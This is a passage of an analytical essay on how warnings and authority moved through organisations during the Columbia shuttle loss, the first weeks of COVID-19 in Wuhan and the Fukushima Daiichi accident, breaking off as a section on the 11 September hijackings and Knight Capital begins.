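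At seven on Friday 24 January, the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some stood in the corridor. The presenters stressed how uncertain their results were, including their use of the Crater model far outside its range, but reported finding no danger to the flight. Their slides dealt mainly with tiles and, in the Board's judgement, played down the main assumptions.

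An hour later McCormack summarised the briefing for Ham's team without the slides. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. But he called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and did not mention how far the team had gone beyond its intended use. Ham asked whether the absence of a burn-through meant that NASA would only have to replace tiles, and McCormack agreed. The tile expert, who was not an expert on RCC, then said he saw no danger. People listening by phone couldn't hear him, so Ham repeated his view for them. The official minutes omitted the whole discussion. The night before, a flight director had emailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

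Each handover removed some of the doubt, but the engineers' own conclusion was wrong too. On 27 January Rocha and several colleagues told a manager that they agreed there was no danger to the flight, though most of them still wanted images. If McCormack had relayed the full briefing, the managers would still have received a mistaken answer, but they would also have been told clearly how uncertain it was, and that uncertainty was the best argument for taking photographs.

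Bad news also reached fewer people than good news in the last week of the mission. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear engineer at NASA's Langley centre, simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group, including the debris team, but sent the worst scenarios only to his own managers and a few engineers.

### Whether images could have saved the crew

At the Board's request, NASA worked out what it could have done if it had known about the damage. It assumed that managers asked for images by 18 January, that these proved inconclusive, and that astronauts then found the hole on a spacewalk on 20 January. The crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February by resting to breathe out less carbon dioxide. Another shuttle, Atlantis, was due to launch on 1 March. Ground crews working around the clock could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary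 tests, which would have left five days to reach Columbia and bring the seven astronauts across. NASA called this challenging but feasible, provided that nothing went wrong in preparing Atlantis and that NASA was willing to expose a second crew to the same foam problem. The alternative was to plug the hole with scraps of metal and a bag of frozen water, which NASA rated high risk.

The rescue depended on establishing the damage before 22 January. Page asked in time, but White and Rocha did not ask until the 21st, and Ham ended the effort on the 22nd. On this estimate, the five days that Page's request spent with Hale may have mattered more than Ham's cancellation. The deadline was not absolute, but each day of delay would have shortened the five-day window at both ends, because Atlantis would have been ready later and the crew, having started to save air later, would have run out sooner.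 Before the final report, the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, testified to Congress about the images, and Furniss reported in 2003 that it was unknown whether they would have changed the outcome.

People at the time could tell that this strike was different, though the hindsight objection has some force. Foam had hit orbiters for two decades without destroying one, so a report of another strike was close to what Wohlstetter called noise. But the contractor classed this strike on the first day as outside previous experience. On the afternoon of the cancellation, Austin wrote to Ham that NASA had never been able to rule out a catastrophe from debris, and he listed the RCC panels among the critical areas. Responding to every similar signal would also have taken little effort, because foam came off the left bipod ramp on only about one flight in ten. After a heavy debris strike in 1988, Mission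 Control had the crew inspect the orbiter on the second day of the flight.

So the managers had good reason to look, even if they could not have known what they would find. The Board went further, finding that the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the foam's effect on both tiles and RCC (reproduced by Spaceflight Now). This finding is harder to accept, since the engineers who had this information reached the opposite conclusion.

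### What NASA changed

The Board blamed the programme's management practices as much as the foam, according to an extract on Spaceflight Now. It recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them. According to NASA, the Board insisted that this authority have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Ham had both kinds of responsibility, and she was also helping to prepare the next launch, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. Headquarters was so intent on finishing a stage of the space station by 19 February 2004 that it sent staff a screensaver counting down to the date.

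NASA already had separate safety staff, but their representatives at the debris meetings were passive, and the agency's most senior safety official left the decision about images to the shuttle managers. An independent authority is a stronger remedy because it can make decisions itself. In 2003 NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center at Langley, where engineers review technical problems independently of the programmes concerned.

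The Board also wanted routine images of every flight. From the first flight after the accident, in July 2005, shuttles approaching the space station did a slow backflip so that the station's crew could photograph the heat shield. Engineers no longer had to prove a need for those photographs, because the crew took them on every visit.

NASA's administrator appointed a panel in July 2003 to check the 15 changes that the Board wanted before the shuttle flew again, according to SpaceRef. In 2005 the panel, called the Return to Flight Task Group, found that NASA had met the recommendation on ground cameras but not those on stopping foam loss and toughening the orbiter. These findings concern equipment and don't show whether managers would now listen to a worried engineer. The shuttle's 22 later flights, all completed without losing a crew, don't show this either. At the earlier rate of two losses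 in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was (111/113)^22, or about two in three.

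## The first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan: a reporting system that depended on permission

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that doctors in Wuhan, in central China, first noticed in December 2019. Unlike NASA's engineers, who had no dependable way to raise concerns with the people running the flight, Chinese hospitals had been able since 2004 to report dangerous infections directly to national authorities within hours. The system helped little in the first weeks of the outbreak because its designers had planned for diseases that doctors already knew, and because local officials could still delay hospitals' reports.

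### What China built after SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a related coronavirus, broke out in China in late 2002. At the time, a provincial government needed the Ministry of Health's authorisation to announce an epidemic, according to *Beyond pilotitis*. The list of diseases that local governments had to report was also short and did not include what doctors were diagnosing as atypical pneumonia. The national government at first denied the extent of the outbreak and later had to reform disease control in a hurry, according to *Communicable disease control in China*.

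Reports on listed diseases were also slow. Until the mid-1980s, counties sent monthly totals by post, and these took 30 to 40 days to pass through the city and the province to the ministry, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers were introduced later, but the data still went through every level until the end of 2003.

In early 2004 the government opened an online system in which hospitals enter cases directly, so no intermediate office has to forward them. The system cost 730 million yuan, and 98 per cent of health facilities at county level and above were using it by April 2014, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. Doctors have two hours from diagnosis to report SARS, pulmonary anthrax and the most dangerous class of diseases, and 24 hours to report the rest, according to *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates*.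 *Addressing unforeseen public health risks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would ideally respond effectively four hours after a local clinic detected an epidemic disease.

*Medical Insurance Information Systems in China* notes that China had centralised its information, but the people who produced the data still had no authority to publish them. Official criteria tell doctors what to report for a listed disease, but *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* explains that someone first had to establish the cause of a new, unlisted disease. Doctors therefore classed early COVID-19 cases as ordinary viral pneumonia, which is common every year, and left them out of the system. According to *Early Warning of Infectious Diseases in Hospitals*, the software also did not raise an alarm about unusual clusters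 automatically.

The system seems to have coped better with familiar diseases. Zhang and colleagues took events from interviews at two Chinese hospitals, official documents and press reports, and sorted them into failures and successes. They classed 229 of 266 COVID-19 events as failures, compared with 34 of 159 for H7N9 bird flu. Journalists write more about failures during a disaster, so the real gap is probably smaller.

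### From the first patients to the lockdown

Accounts of early December disagree. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* states that Wuhan's disease control centre reported a first case to the city's health commission on 8 December, while *Evaluation of China's public health system response to COVID-19* states that higher levels of government heard nothing until 27 December. China's official account, a white paper summarised in *Influence of Strategic Crisis Communication on Public Perceptions during Public Health Crises*, also starts on 27 December, when a provincial hospital reported several cases of unexplained pneumonia to a district disease control centre.

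The next few days are better documented, especially in *COVID-19*, the May 2021 main report of an international inquiry by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. On 24 December, doctors sent a sample from a patient who was not responding to treatment to a private laboratory. They also noticed that many patients, though not all, had been to the Huanan seafood market. One woman had been there, and her husband and son had similar chest scans although they had not. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases. A business publication reported on one of the notices the next morning, and that afternoon the commission announced 27 cases to the public.

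The Chinese government maintains that it reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) immediately. The Independent Panel found that WHO heard about it on 31 December in three ways, none of which was a message from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control authority had seen media reports and asked for details, a translated press report appeared on ProMED, an online disease-alert service, and WHO's office in China noticed the city's public bulletin. The first two began with press coverage of a notice meant for hospitals. Chinese officials briefed WHO on 3 January, when they had 44 cases.

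On 2 January, national television reported that eight doctors had been punished for "rumor-mongering". *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (Associated Press, 2020) reports that this frightened staff throughout Wuhan's hospitals. Citing Chinese media, the article also reports that officials made hospital staff go to their supervisors before sending information higher. Officials required both a positive test and a sample sequenced in Beijing to confirm a case.

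Expert teams from Beijing narrowed the search further, to people with severe pneumonia who had visited the market. In two later studies, only 55 to 66 per cent of the early laboratory-confirmed cases had a known link to the market, so this rule would have missed at least a third of them. It also made human-to-human transmission very hard to detect, because it excluded anyone who caught the disease from a relative without having visited the market.

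Most of what is known about the next stage comes from leaked material. Internal CDC bulletins obtained by the Associated Press record no new cases from 5 January until 17 January, although hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere. During this period, officials gathered in Wuhan for the province's two biggest political meetings of the year. Reporters could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them, but evidence from Shenzhen, far to the south, suggests a failure at the national level. The microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed there on 12 January that six members of one family had the virus. He said he had informed CDC branches at every level, including Beijing, but the national figures did not include these patients until 19 January.

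On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. The Associated Press obtained a memo of it from an anonymous source and confirmed the contents with two other people. Over the following week, officials prepared for an epidemic that they were playing down in public:

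| Date | Among health officials and hospitals | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Ma calls the situation the most severe challenge since SARS. The memo warns of possible human transmission and tells all regions to prepare for a pandemic. | Officials point to a total of 41 cases. |
| 15 January | The CDC begins its highest level of emergency response. | Li Qun, head of the CDC's emergency centre, says on television that the risk of sustained human transmission is low. |
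| 18 and 19 January | A leading Beijing hospital orders strict isolation, and staff at another prepare hundreds of beds. | There is still no national warning. |
| 20 January | The central government adds COVID-19 to the online reporting system. | President Xi Jinping calls for every possible measure, and the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirms human transmission on television. |

*Insights from the comparisons of SARS-CoV and COVID-19 outbreaks* gives the date on which COVID-19 was added to the online system. Hubei, the province around Wuhan, had instructions to reduce large public gatherings. The South China Morning Post reported in *Wuhan mayor under pressure to resign over response to coronavirus outbreak* that more than 40,000 people still attended a New Year gathering in the city that weekend.

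On 23 January the authorities locked down Wuhan. The Independent Panel's main report gives 830 cases and 25 deaths at that point, while its companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), gives 581 cases and 17 deaths.

China's National Health Commission confirmed to the Associated Press that the teleconference took place. It had already published a notice about it in February, without the key details. The commission said that it had published information in an "open, transparent, responsible and timely manner", and a foreign ministry spokesman called allegations of a cover-up groundless.

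### Careers, permission and doubt

A Chinese mayor's next post depends on his party superiors rather than on voters, so he has reason to worry about how those superiors will react to bad news. Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, told the Associated Press that political repression under Xi had raised the stakes for local officials and made them reluctant to step out of line.

A hypothetical example shows how this can silence someone who is neither foolish nor callous. Suppose a mayor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a cluster of pneumonia will become an epidemic. He would lose one point of standing with his superiors for a false alarm, and ten for staying silent about a real epidemic. On average, he would lose 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 points by warning the public and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 by staying silent. Silence is therefore better for his standing, even though a 5 per cent chance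 of an epidemic is ample reason to warn the public. He would lose even less by staying silent if he could later blame a lack of permission.

The evidence that such motives affected reporting in Wuhan is mostly circumstantial. Wuhan recorded no new cases during the provincial meetings, then four on 17 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after. The timing looks suspicious, but it isn't enough to show that anyone held back cases for the sake of the meetings. After the teleconference, national officials had also distributed test kits and relaxed the criteria for confirming a case, and either change could have produced the rise.

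In a television interview on 27 January, Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, admitted that the city had released information late and said that by law a local government could disclose it only "after being authorized", according to China Daily's *Wuhan mayor says will resign if it helps control outbreak*. He also offered to resign, Caixin reported in *Wuhan Mayor Offers to Resign Over Coronavirus Response* (2020).

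This defence has some merit, because local governments gained clear legal authority to disclose the outbreak only on 20 January, when the National Health Commission made COVID-19 a notifiable disease. The need for approval dated from the time of SARS, although the government had since replaced the reporting system. But Zhou's explanation covers only what the city told the public, not why cases failed to reach national officials. The city could also have cancelled a New Year gathering without announcing an epidemic. *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* suggests that upward reporting had a different problem, because no rule required immediate reports of a new disease and local governments therefore had more discretion over whether to send them. Zhou conceded in the interview that the city had not made enough use of the information it had.

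The science was also uncertain. COVID-19 begins much like many other illnesses, and the Independent Panel concluded that the evidence for human-to-human transmission was not definitive in December, though by the end of the month there were signs that it was likely. WHO kept reporting a lack of definitive evidence until its regional office announced limited human-to-human transmission on 19 January. The Panel's companion volume warns against treating the right decisions as obvious in hindsight, given the "radical uncertainty" about a new disease.

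Even so, the Wuhan cases were a stronger signal than an ordinary winter cluster of pneumonia. Commercial sequencing had already found signs of a new coronavirus similar to the one that causes SARS, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology had almost the whole genome by 2 January. Nobody could be sure how the new disease spread, but doctors were required to report SARS within two hours.

The way officials handled reports also caused some of the doubt. When the second team of experts was in Wuhan looking for evidence of human transmission, more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had already fallen ill. Infected staff are among the clearest signs that patients can pass on a disease, but officials were obstructing medical workers who tried to report such cases. On 11 January Wang Guangfa, a member of the expert team, announced that the spread was "controlled", according to *Comparing the Scope and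 Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*. He fell ill soon after returning to Beijing, and in March he wrote that he had always suspected human transmission.

The Independent Panel proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that health authorities assume a new respiratory pathogen spreads between people unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise. Columbia's engineers needed a similar rule, since they too had to prove the danger before anyone would look for it. But the rule would not help if local officials withheld the first report.

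### What an earlier response would have prevented

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by delay comes from Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*. They modelled how the epidemic spread through daily travel between Chinese cities, using case data and anonymised movement records. They then changed the dates in the model for measures such as isolating patients, reducing contact and restricting travel, and compared the results.

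With the measures China actually took, the model gives 114,325 cases in mainland China by 29 February 2020, and the middle half of its estimates run from about 77,000 to 165,000. Without any measures there would have been about 67 times as many. The table sets the effect of earlier action beside what people knew at the time, counting back from the lockdown on 23 January:

| Start of measures | Reduction in cases | Cases left | What people knew by then |
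|---|---|---|---|
| One week earlier, 16 January | 66% | about 39,000 | Health officials had orders to prepare for a pandemic. |
| Two weeks earlier, 9 January | 86% | about 16,000 | Scientists had isolated the virus, and a test was a day away. |
| Three weeks earlier, 2 January | 95% | about 5,700 | Wuhan had a few dozen known cases, and virologists had just sequenced the genome. |

These reductions are about what we would expect if cases doubled every four and a half to five days. At that rate, the number of cases would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in the six days between the teleconference and the public warning.

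The 95 per cent figure shows how fast the virus was spreading, but it is a poor measure of official failure. No government would have locked down a city over a few dozen cases of a disease for which it had no test. The figure for one week is more relevant, because by 16 January national officials had recognised the danger. Even this figure overstates the harm done by six days of public silence, because health officials were already telling hospitals to identify suspected cases and open fever clinics. Ray Yip, a former head of the American CDC's office in China, considered the delay in warning the public "not an unreasonable" one for this reason. A public warning would still have mattered, because people who did not know about the disease had no reason to avoid crowded banquets.

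The model also relies on case counts, which Lai and colleagues took from the websites of Chinese health authorities and from Sina News. Officials had recorded no new cases for much of January. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* gives China's reported total for the whole of 2020 as 96,972 cases. The model's estimate for February is already higher than that, so it does allow for missing cases, but nobody can check exactly how many it should add. The model also assumes that the authorities could have imposed the same measures earlier and that people would have obeyed them with far fewer deaths to persuade them.

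Direct comparisons between cities show a smaller effect over a shorter period. One study described in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* found that cities that took more than two control measures before their first confirmed case had 37 per cent fewer cases in the following week than cities that acted later. This comparison uses real outbreaks, but cities that acted early may also have differed in other ways.

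The most useful result for the question of information flow is that finding and isolating patients early prevented more infections than either restricting travel or reducing contact. The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's review of *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* adds that the travel restrictions came too late to make much difference to the total number of infections. Patients can be isolated early without closing a city, but they have to be counted first, and the narrow case definition had prevented that.

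### Central power after 20 January

National leaders moved very fast once they decided to act openly. The authorities shut down Wuhan's public transport and travel out of the city on 23 January. Other cities in Hubei announced similar lockdowns over the next few days, and the rest of China introduced social distancing, as Bushman, Worby and colleagues (2021) describe in *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset*. *Policy disparities in response to the first wave of COVID-19* reports that China had fewer than 100 new cases a day from 6 March. A joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts judged that the measures had rapidly reduced transmission, although the Independent Panel's companion volume notes that they also caused severe hardship.

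China's defenders have a fair point when they compare its response with other governments'. China Daily quotes the view that China achieved "decisive outcomes in three months", and Li Liming, a public health professor at Peking University, criticised the many countries that waited through February. The Independent Panel agrees that February was a "lost month". WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January, but most countries did not take concerted action until March. Their governments had the information that Wuhan's public had lacked, and many still preferred to wait and see.

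The Independent Panel found that countries responded best when it was clear who could decide, different levels of government could work together, and leaders heeded scientific advice. These findings support a strong centre, but they don't justify making local doctors and officials wait for its permission to raise an alarm. The highest-level responses began only between 23 and 25 January, a delay that the political scientist Chen (2020) blamed on the flow of information through government. The success of the lockdown does not excuse the delay in the weeks before it. In its interim report of January 2021, the panel concluded that both local and national health authorities in China could have acted more forcefully, as The Week reported in *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

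China already separates warnings from decisions for typhoons. Zhang and colleagues point out that meteorologists choose the warning level on professional grounds, and the government then decides whether to suspend work. Under a similar arrangement for disease, Wuhan's doctors could have announced a suspicious cluster of cases in December without asking the mayor, and the government would still have decided whether to close the city.

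Doctors would sometimes be wrong. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, warned that health officials who raise the alarm too early can lose the credibility they need to mobilise the public. Graded warnings, like those for typhoons, would reduce this risk, because a doctor could report several unexplained cases of pneumonia without claiming that an epidemic had begun.

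## Fukushima, 2011: head office and government directing a plant they could not see

Wuhan's mayor said he could not inform the public without permission from above. The site manager at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan received an instruction from above that he thought dangerous, and only pretended to follow it. A few hours later, operators there shut down a reactor's cooling system, and the manager did not hear about it for more than an hour.

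### From the control rooms to the fifth floor

Three of the plant's six reactors, Units 1 to 3, were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on the afternoon of 11 March 2011. They shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and melts unless water cools it. The earthquake cut the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded the switchboard and the emergency generator, according to *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* (Suzuki, 2026). Units 1 and 2 also lost their battery power, and staff took batteries out of buses to get the gauges working again.

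A shift supervisor ran each control room, which served two reactors. The supervisor made most operating decisions but had to consult the site's emergency centre, run by site manager Masao Yoshida, before taking a step with serious consequences. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could follow the emergency centre's discussions by video link from its head office in Tokyo. TEPCO staff passed the news to a government emergency centre, which passed it on to a crisis centre in the basement of the prime minister's office.

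Prime Minister Naoto Kan and his ministers made many of the main decisions on the fifth floor of that building. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee found in *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the closing chapter of its final report, that people on the fifth floor often lacked information that people in the basement had. Those on the fifth floor did not know about TEPCO's video link until they visited the company's head office on 15 March. Under the official plan, Kan was to delegate some of his powers to a headquarters near the plant, but the regulator's staff never got his approval. The local headquarters repeatedly asked about the delegation, then acted as though Kan had approved it.

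### Venting and the prime minister's visit

The first long delay began at the plant. Unit 1 had a backup cooling system called an isolation condenser, which stopped working when the power failed. The unit's operators came to doubt that it was cooling the reactor, but Yoshida's centre and head office believed until late that evening that it was. The committee's interim account, *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, concludes that both could have noticed the failure soon after the tsunami if they had properly assessed what the operators told them.

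Yoshida had asked his staff at 17:12 to consider pumping in water with fire engines. No team thought this was its job, and none seriously took it up until about two in the morning. Steady pumping began at 05:46, more than 14 hours after the condenser failed.

By midnight the pressure inside Unit 1's containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, was above its permitted maximum. Yoshida ordered preparations for venting, which releases radioactive steam so that the containment does not burst. TEPCO's president approved by half past one, and Kan and the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, also agreed. But just before the press conference at about three o'clock, a TEPCO director thought Unit 2 would be vented first, while the head of the nuclear regulator thought it would be Unit 1. They could not find out who was right, so they announced the venting without naming a reactor.

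As the hours passed, some people in Tokyo suspected that staff at the plant were hesitating. Kaieda issued a formal order to vent at 06:50, and Kan arrived by helicopter at 07:11. Yoshida felt he could not spare any of his executives, so he met Kan and his party without them. Yoshida promised to start venting at about nine.

The committee found no evidence of hesitation. A minister's order could not have made any of the work faster. Operators normally opened the vent valves by pressing buttons, but without power they had to find the valves on drawings and open them by hand in a dark, radioactive building. Staff at the site also agreed to wait until nearby residents had left, and went ahead when they mistakenly believed this had happened. Two operators partly opened one valve, but the next pair turned back because of the radiation. Staff eventually found a compressor in a contractor's office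 and used it to open another valve, and the pressure fell at about 14:30.

The committee thought Kan's visit had apparently not affected the venting, but questioned whether he should have left his office and taken up the time of people handling the emergency. Kan told the committee that he had needed to talk to Yoshida directly and considered the meeting productive. The information reaching him was indeed poor, but a screen showing TEPCO's video link would have helped him for much longer than a visit of less than an hour, without taking Yoshida away from his work.

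### The order to stop the seawater

By the afternoon of 12 March the fire engines had used up the fresh water nearby, and workers had almost finished laying hoses to pump seawater into Unit 1. At 15:36 an explosion, probably of hydrogen, wrecked the reactor building and injured five workers. It also damaged the hoses, so the crew had to start again among radioactive debris.

At 17:55 Kaieda ordered TEPCO to fill the reactor with seawater. When he told Kan, Kan asked whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. According to the committee's tentative interim account, Haruki Madarame, chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, replied that this was not much of a worry. According to the final report, he did not deny the possibility. Kan wanted the question examined further. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO representative in the room, knew that the explosion had damaged the hoses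 and said the site might need another hour or two. The meeting therefore adjourned until about 19:30.

The crew was quicker than he expected, and seawater began to flow at 19:04. Takekuro then phoned Yoshida and asked whether the site had the pumps it needed. Yoshida told him the injection had already started. Takekuro asked him to stop it because the prime minister's office was still discussing the matter.

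Yoshida feared that if he stopped the water, he would not know when he could restart it. He consulted head office and a TEPCO vice-president over the video link, and they told him he had no choice. Yoshida then called over the man in charge of the pumping and quietly told him to ignore the order he was about to hear. Soon afterwards Yoshida ordered a stop loudly enough for the whole room to hear, but the pumping continued.

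| Who | What they knew or believed at about half past seven |
|---|---|
| Yoshida, the man in charge of pumping and a few others | Seawater had been flowing since 19:04. |
| Most of the site centre and TEPCO's head office | The injection had started and then stopped. |
| The government's emergency centre and the basement of the prime minister's office | The injection had started and then stopped, and the site was waiting for Kan. |
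| Kan and Kaieda on the fifth floor | Nobody had told them that it had started. |

Kan gave his approval soon after the meeting resumed. At 20:20 Yoshida ordered his staff to "resume" the injection, and TEPCO described the earlier pumping as a test.

Kan had asked a question, and Takekuro turned it into an instruction to stop. The only formal order in force was Kaieda's order to inject water. The Investigation Committee's final report criticises TEPCO's managers for asking for a stop without much thought, and the experts in the room for not telling Kan that leaving the reactor without water was the greater danger. The committee also considered it inappropriate for a prime minister's office to lead the technical response from the start. It thought the government should monitor the operator's response and intervene only if that is inadequate.

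A separate commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, reached the broader verdict that the accident was "clearly 'man-made'", as Common Dreams reported in *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). Its proposals included a review of the laws on nuclear power and requirements for a new regulator. They address problems in how Japan had supervised its plants before the earthquake, which better communication on 12 March could not have fixed.

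Kan's question was a fair one, but it didn't require stopping the seawater. At 20:45 the site decided to add boric acid to guard against a new chain reaction, and this could be done while the water kept flowing. Stopping was dangerous here, though it is often the cautious choice in an emergency. Anyone who designs stop authority therefore has to decide which activities it covers, because a test can usually wait an hour but cooling a hot reactor can't.

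Some critics believed TEPCO held back from using seawater because salt would ruin the reactor. TEPCO rejected this in *The Decision to Inject Seawater*, arguing that it had no other choice once fresh water ran out. The interim account partly supports TEPCO, since head office didn't object when Yoshida decided to restart the work after the explosion.

The worry about ruining a reactor did come up the next morning, in a discussion at the prime minister's office about Unit 3. A TEPCO manager there phoned Yoshida and passed on the opinion that he should use any fresh water first. Yoshida took this to be what Kan wanted. His crew had already prepared a seawater line, but he sent them to look for fresh water among debris and high radiation. The fresh water they found lasted about three hours, and then Unit 3 got no water for 50 minutes while they switched to seawater.

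### How much of the seawater reached the reactor

Neither Yoshida nor the people in Tokyo knew that most of the water was not reaching the reactor. The fire engines pumped it through pipes that branched off to other equipment, and most of it escaped along the branches. TEPCO's *Evaluation into the amounts of water injected to Unit 1* estimates that the engines pumped 32.4 cubic metres an hour on the evening of 12 March and that 10.8 reached the reactor vessel. About half went into the main condenser, part of the turbine system, and the rest into a storage tank.

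On this estimate, the reactor would have received around ten cubic metres less water if pumping had stopped from about 19:25 to 20:20. Pumping stopped later that evening anyway, for about two hours from 21:45. TEPCO's modelling also suggests that the reactor vessel had ruptured before the fire engines pumped in any water. Yoshida's deception therefore probably made little difference to Unit 1. His decision to keep pumping was still sound, because he could not have known any of this.

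Even a third may be too high for part of the night. The calculation assumes that the engines pumped at a constant pressure of 1 megapascal, but a reading from about four o'clock the next morning was only 0.46. TEPCO puts the pressure inside the reactor at 0.5. If both figures are right, little or no water can have entered at that time.

The fire engines supplied several times as much water as the three reactors needed, according to The Japan Times' *Water from fire trucks didn't reach Fukushima No. 1 reactor cores* (2013). But water flowed into the wrong pipes, and radiation was too high for workers to reach the valves and close them off. Someone watching the pumps would have seen plenty of water leaving them, so even a perfect video link would have misled Tokyo.

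### Forecasts that the evacuation planners did not use

Kan's group on the fifth floor also decided which areas to evacuate. Early on 12 March he told everyone within 10 kilometres of the plant to leave, and that evening the group extended the distance to 20 kilometres, although nobody had ever held an emergency drill for the outer area.

Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI for predicting where radiation from an accident would spread. It normally used data on how much radioactive material a plant was releasing, but those data were missing. Staff could still run it with an assumed release, and did, to forecast the likely direction of the radiation, though not the actual dose. But many officials assumed that the missing data made SPEEDI useless for planning an evacuation.

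The education ministry was responsible for SPEEDI, but nobody invited its senior officials to the meetings on evacuation. Nobody at the meetings mentioned the system, so Kan's group did not know to ask for its forecasts. The officials who had the forecasts could have sent them unasked, but the rules did not make clear who should use SPEEDI or publish its results if the local headquarters failed. The committee concluded that if the authorities had distributed the forecasts, towns and residents could have chosen a better time or direction to leave.

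### The shutdown at Unit 3

Unit 3 still had some battery power after the tsunami, and its cooling lasted longer. By the evening of 12 March it depended on a high-pressure injection system designed to pump in a lot of water quickly. To save the battery, the operators were running the system more slowly than its instructions allowed. After 20:36 they also couldn't see the water level. They feared the system might break down or already be delivering too little water. TEPCO later said the flow may have fallen before the system was shut down, The Japan Times reported.

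The operators planned to shut the system down, open a relief valve to lower the pressure in the reactor, and then pump in water with a diesel fire pump. They discussed this with some of the operations staff in Yoshida's centre, who agreed, provided that they could open the valve from the control room, which a lamp on the panel suggested they could.

At 02:42 on 13 March they shut the system down. They tried twice to open the valve, but it stayed shut, probably because the battery could light the lamp but was too weak to move the valve. The pressure in the reactor rose about sevenfold within an hour, far too high for the fire pump to overcome. An attempt to restart the injection system also failed.

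The staff in Yoshida's centre who knew all this did not tell their section chief until 03:55. They were experienced operators, due to take over the control room themselves, and were absorbed in the technical problem. Normally a computer display would have shown everyone the plant's data, so they had not been trained to pass it on by word of mouth. When the chief asked how the system had stopped, someone answered *shudo teishi*, a manual stop. The room was noisy, and he announced *jido teishi*, an automatic stop, which both the site centre and head office believed.

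Staff began looking for batteries at about 06:00 and took ten from employees' cars. They opened the valve shortly after 09:00, and a fire engine began pumping at 09:25, nearly seven hours after the shutdown. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013) puts the time without cooling water at 14 hours for Unit 1 and about six and a half hours for Unit 3.

Yoshida learned of the shutdown late, but that accounts for at most 73 of those 403 minutes. A report before 02:42 would have helped much more, because his staff could have collected more batteries while the old system was still running. They had already used vehicle batteries to power instruments on 11 March. At the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, staff generally checked that a replacement worked before they switched to it, though this was easier because they had outside power.

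### Local authority and a shared picture

In both episodes the people closest to the equipment acted on their own judgement and had reasonable grounds for wanting to do what they did. The episodes differed in what the people above them could have contributed. Tokyo had no information that Yoshida needed to decide about the seawater. The operators at Unit 3 needed batteries and someone to question their plan, and Yoshida's centre could have provided both if the right people had known.

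The operators asked for a second opinion from colleagues with much the same training. Neither the operators nor their colleagues knew whether the valve would open at such a low pressure, so the second opinion added little protection, as when two reviewers rely on the same incomplete dashboard. The shutdown was effectively irreversible because restarting the system took far more battery power than stopping it. A step that is so hard to undo justifies first asking someone with different knowledge, even when the operators have the right to decide.

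Because Yoshida hid his refusal, head office and much of the government believed for about an hour that Unit 1 was getting no water. If the seawater had caused trouble in that time, they would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. He can hardly be blamed for hiding it, since he had already argued his case to head office and lost. If he had clearly had the right to keep cooling a reactor over any objection, he could have continued openly. On an aircraft carrier, authority shifts to whoever knows the problem best and the crew can see that it has shifted, whereas only a handful of people at Fukushima knew.

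On 15 March the government and TEPCO set up a joint headquarters at TEPCO's head office, and information reached ministers much better from then on. For other emergencies, the Investigation Committee recommended giving officials access to the information in their own buildings rather than relying on a move to the company's head office, partly because some power companies have their head offices far from Tokyo. With the video link, Kan's group could have learned on 12 March that the seawater was flowing. The link would not have shown them the shutdown at Unit 3 before 03:55, because until then nobody had announced it in the room the link covered.

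## Events faster than the chain of approval: the 11 September hijackings and Knight Capital

The 11 September hijackings and the Knight Capital failure happened too quickly for people to send a question up several levels and wait for the answer, so a good deal depended on what they already had permission to do. During the Fukushima accident, by contrast, officials had time to adjourn a meeting about injecting seawater. When al-Qaeda hijackers seized four American airliners on 11 September 2001, the US military had nine minutes' notice of the first and heard about the others too late to do anything. In August 2012 the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading.

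### How notice of the hijackings travelled

The first chapter of the report by the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, reconstructs the morning of 11 September 2001 from tapes, logs and radar data. Controllers at 22 regional centres of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tracked aircraft between airports. A Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, oversaw traffic across the country, and the agency's headquarters was in Washington.

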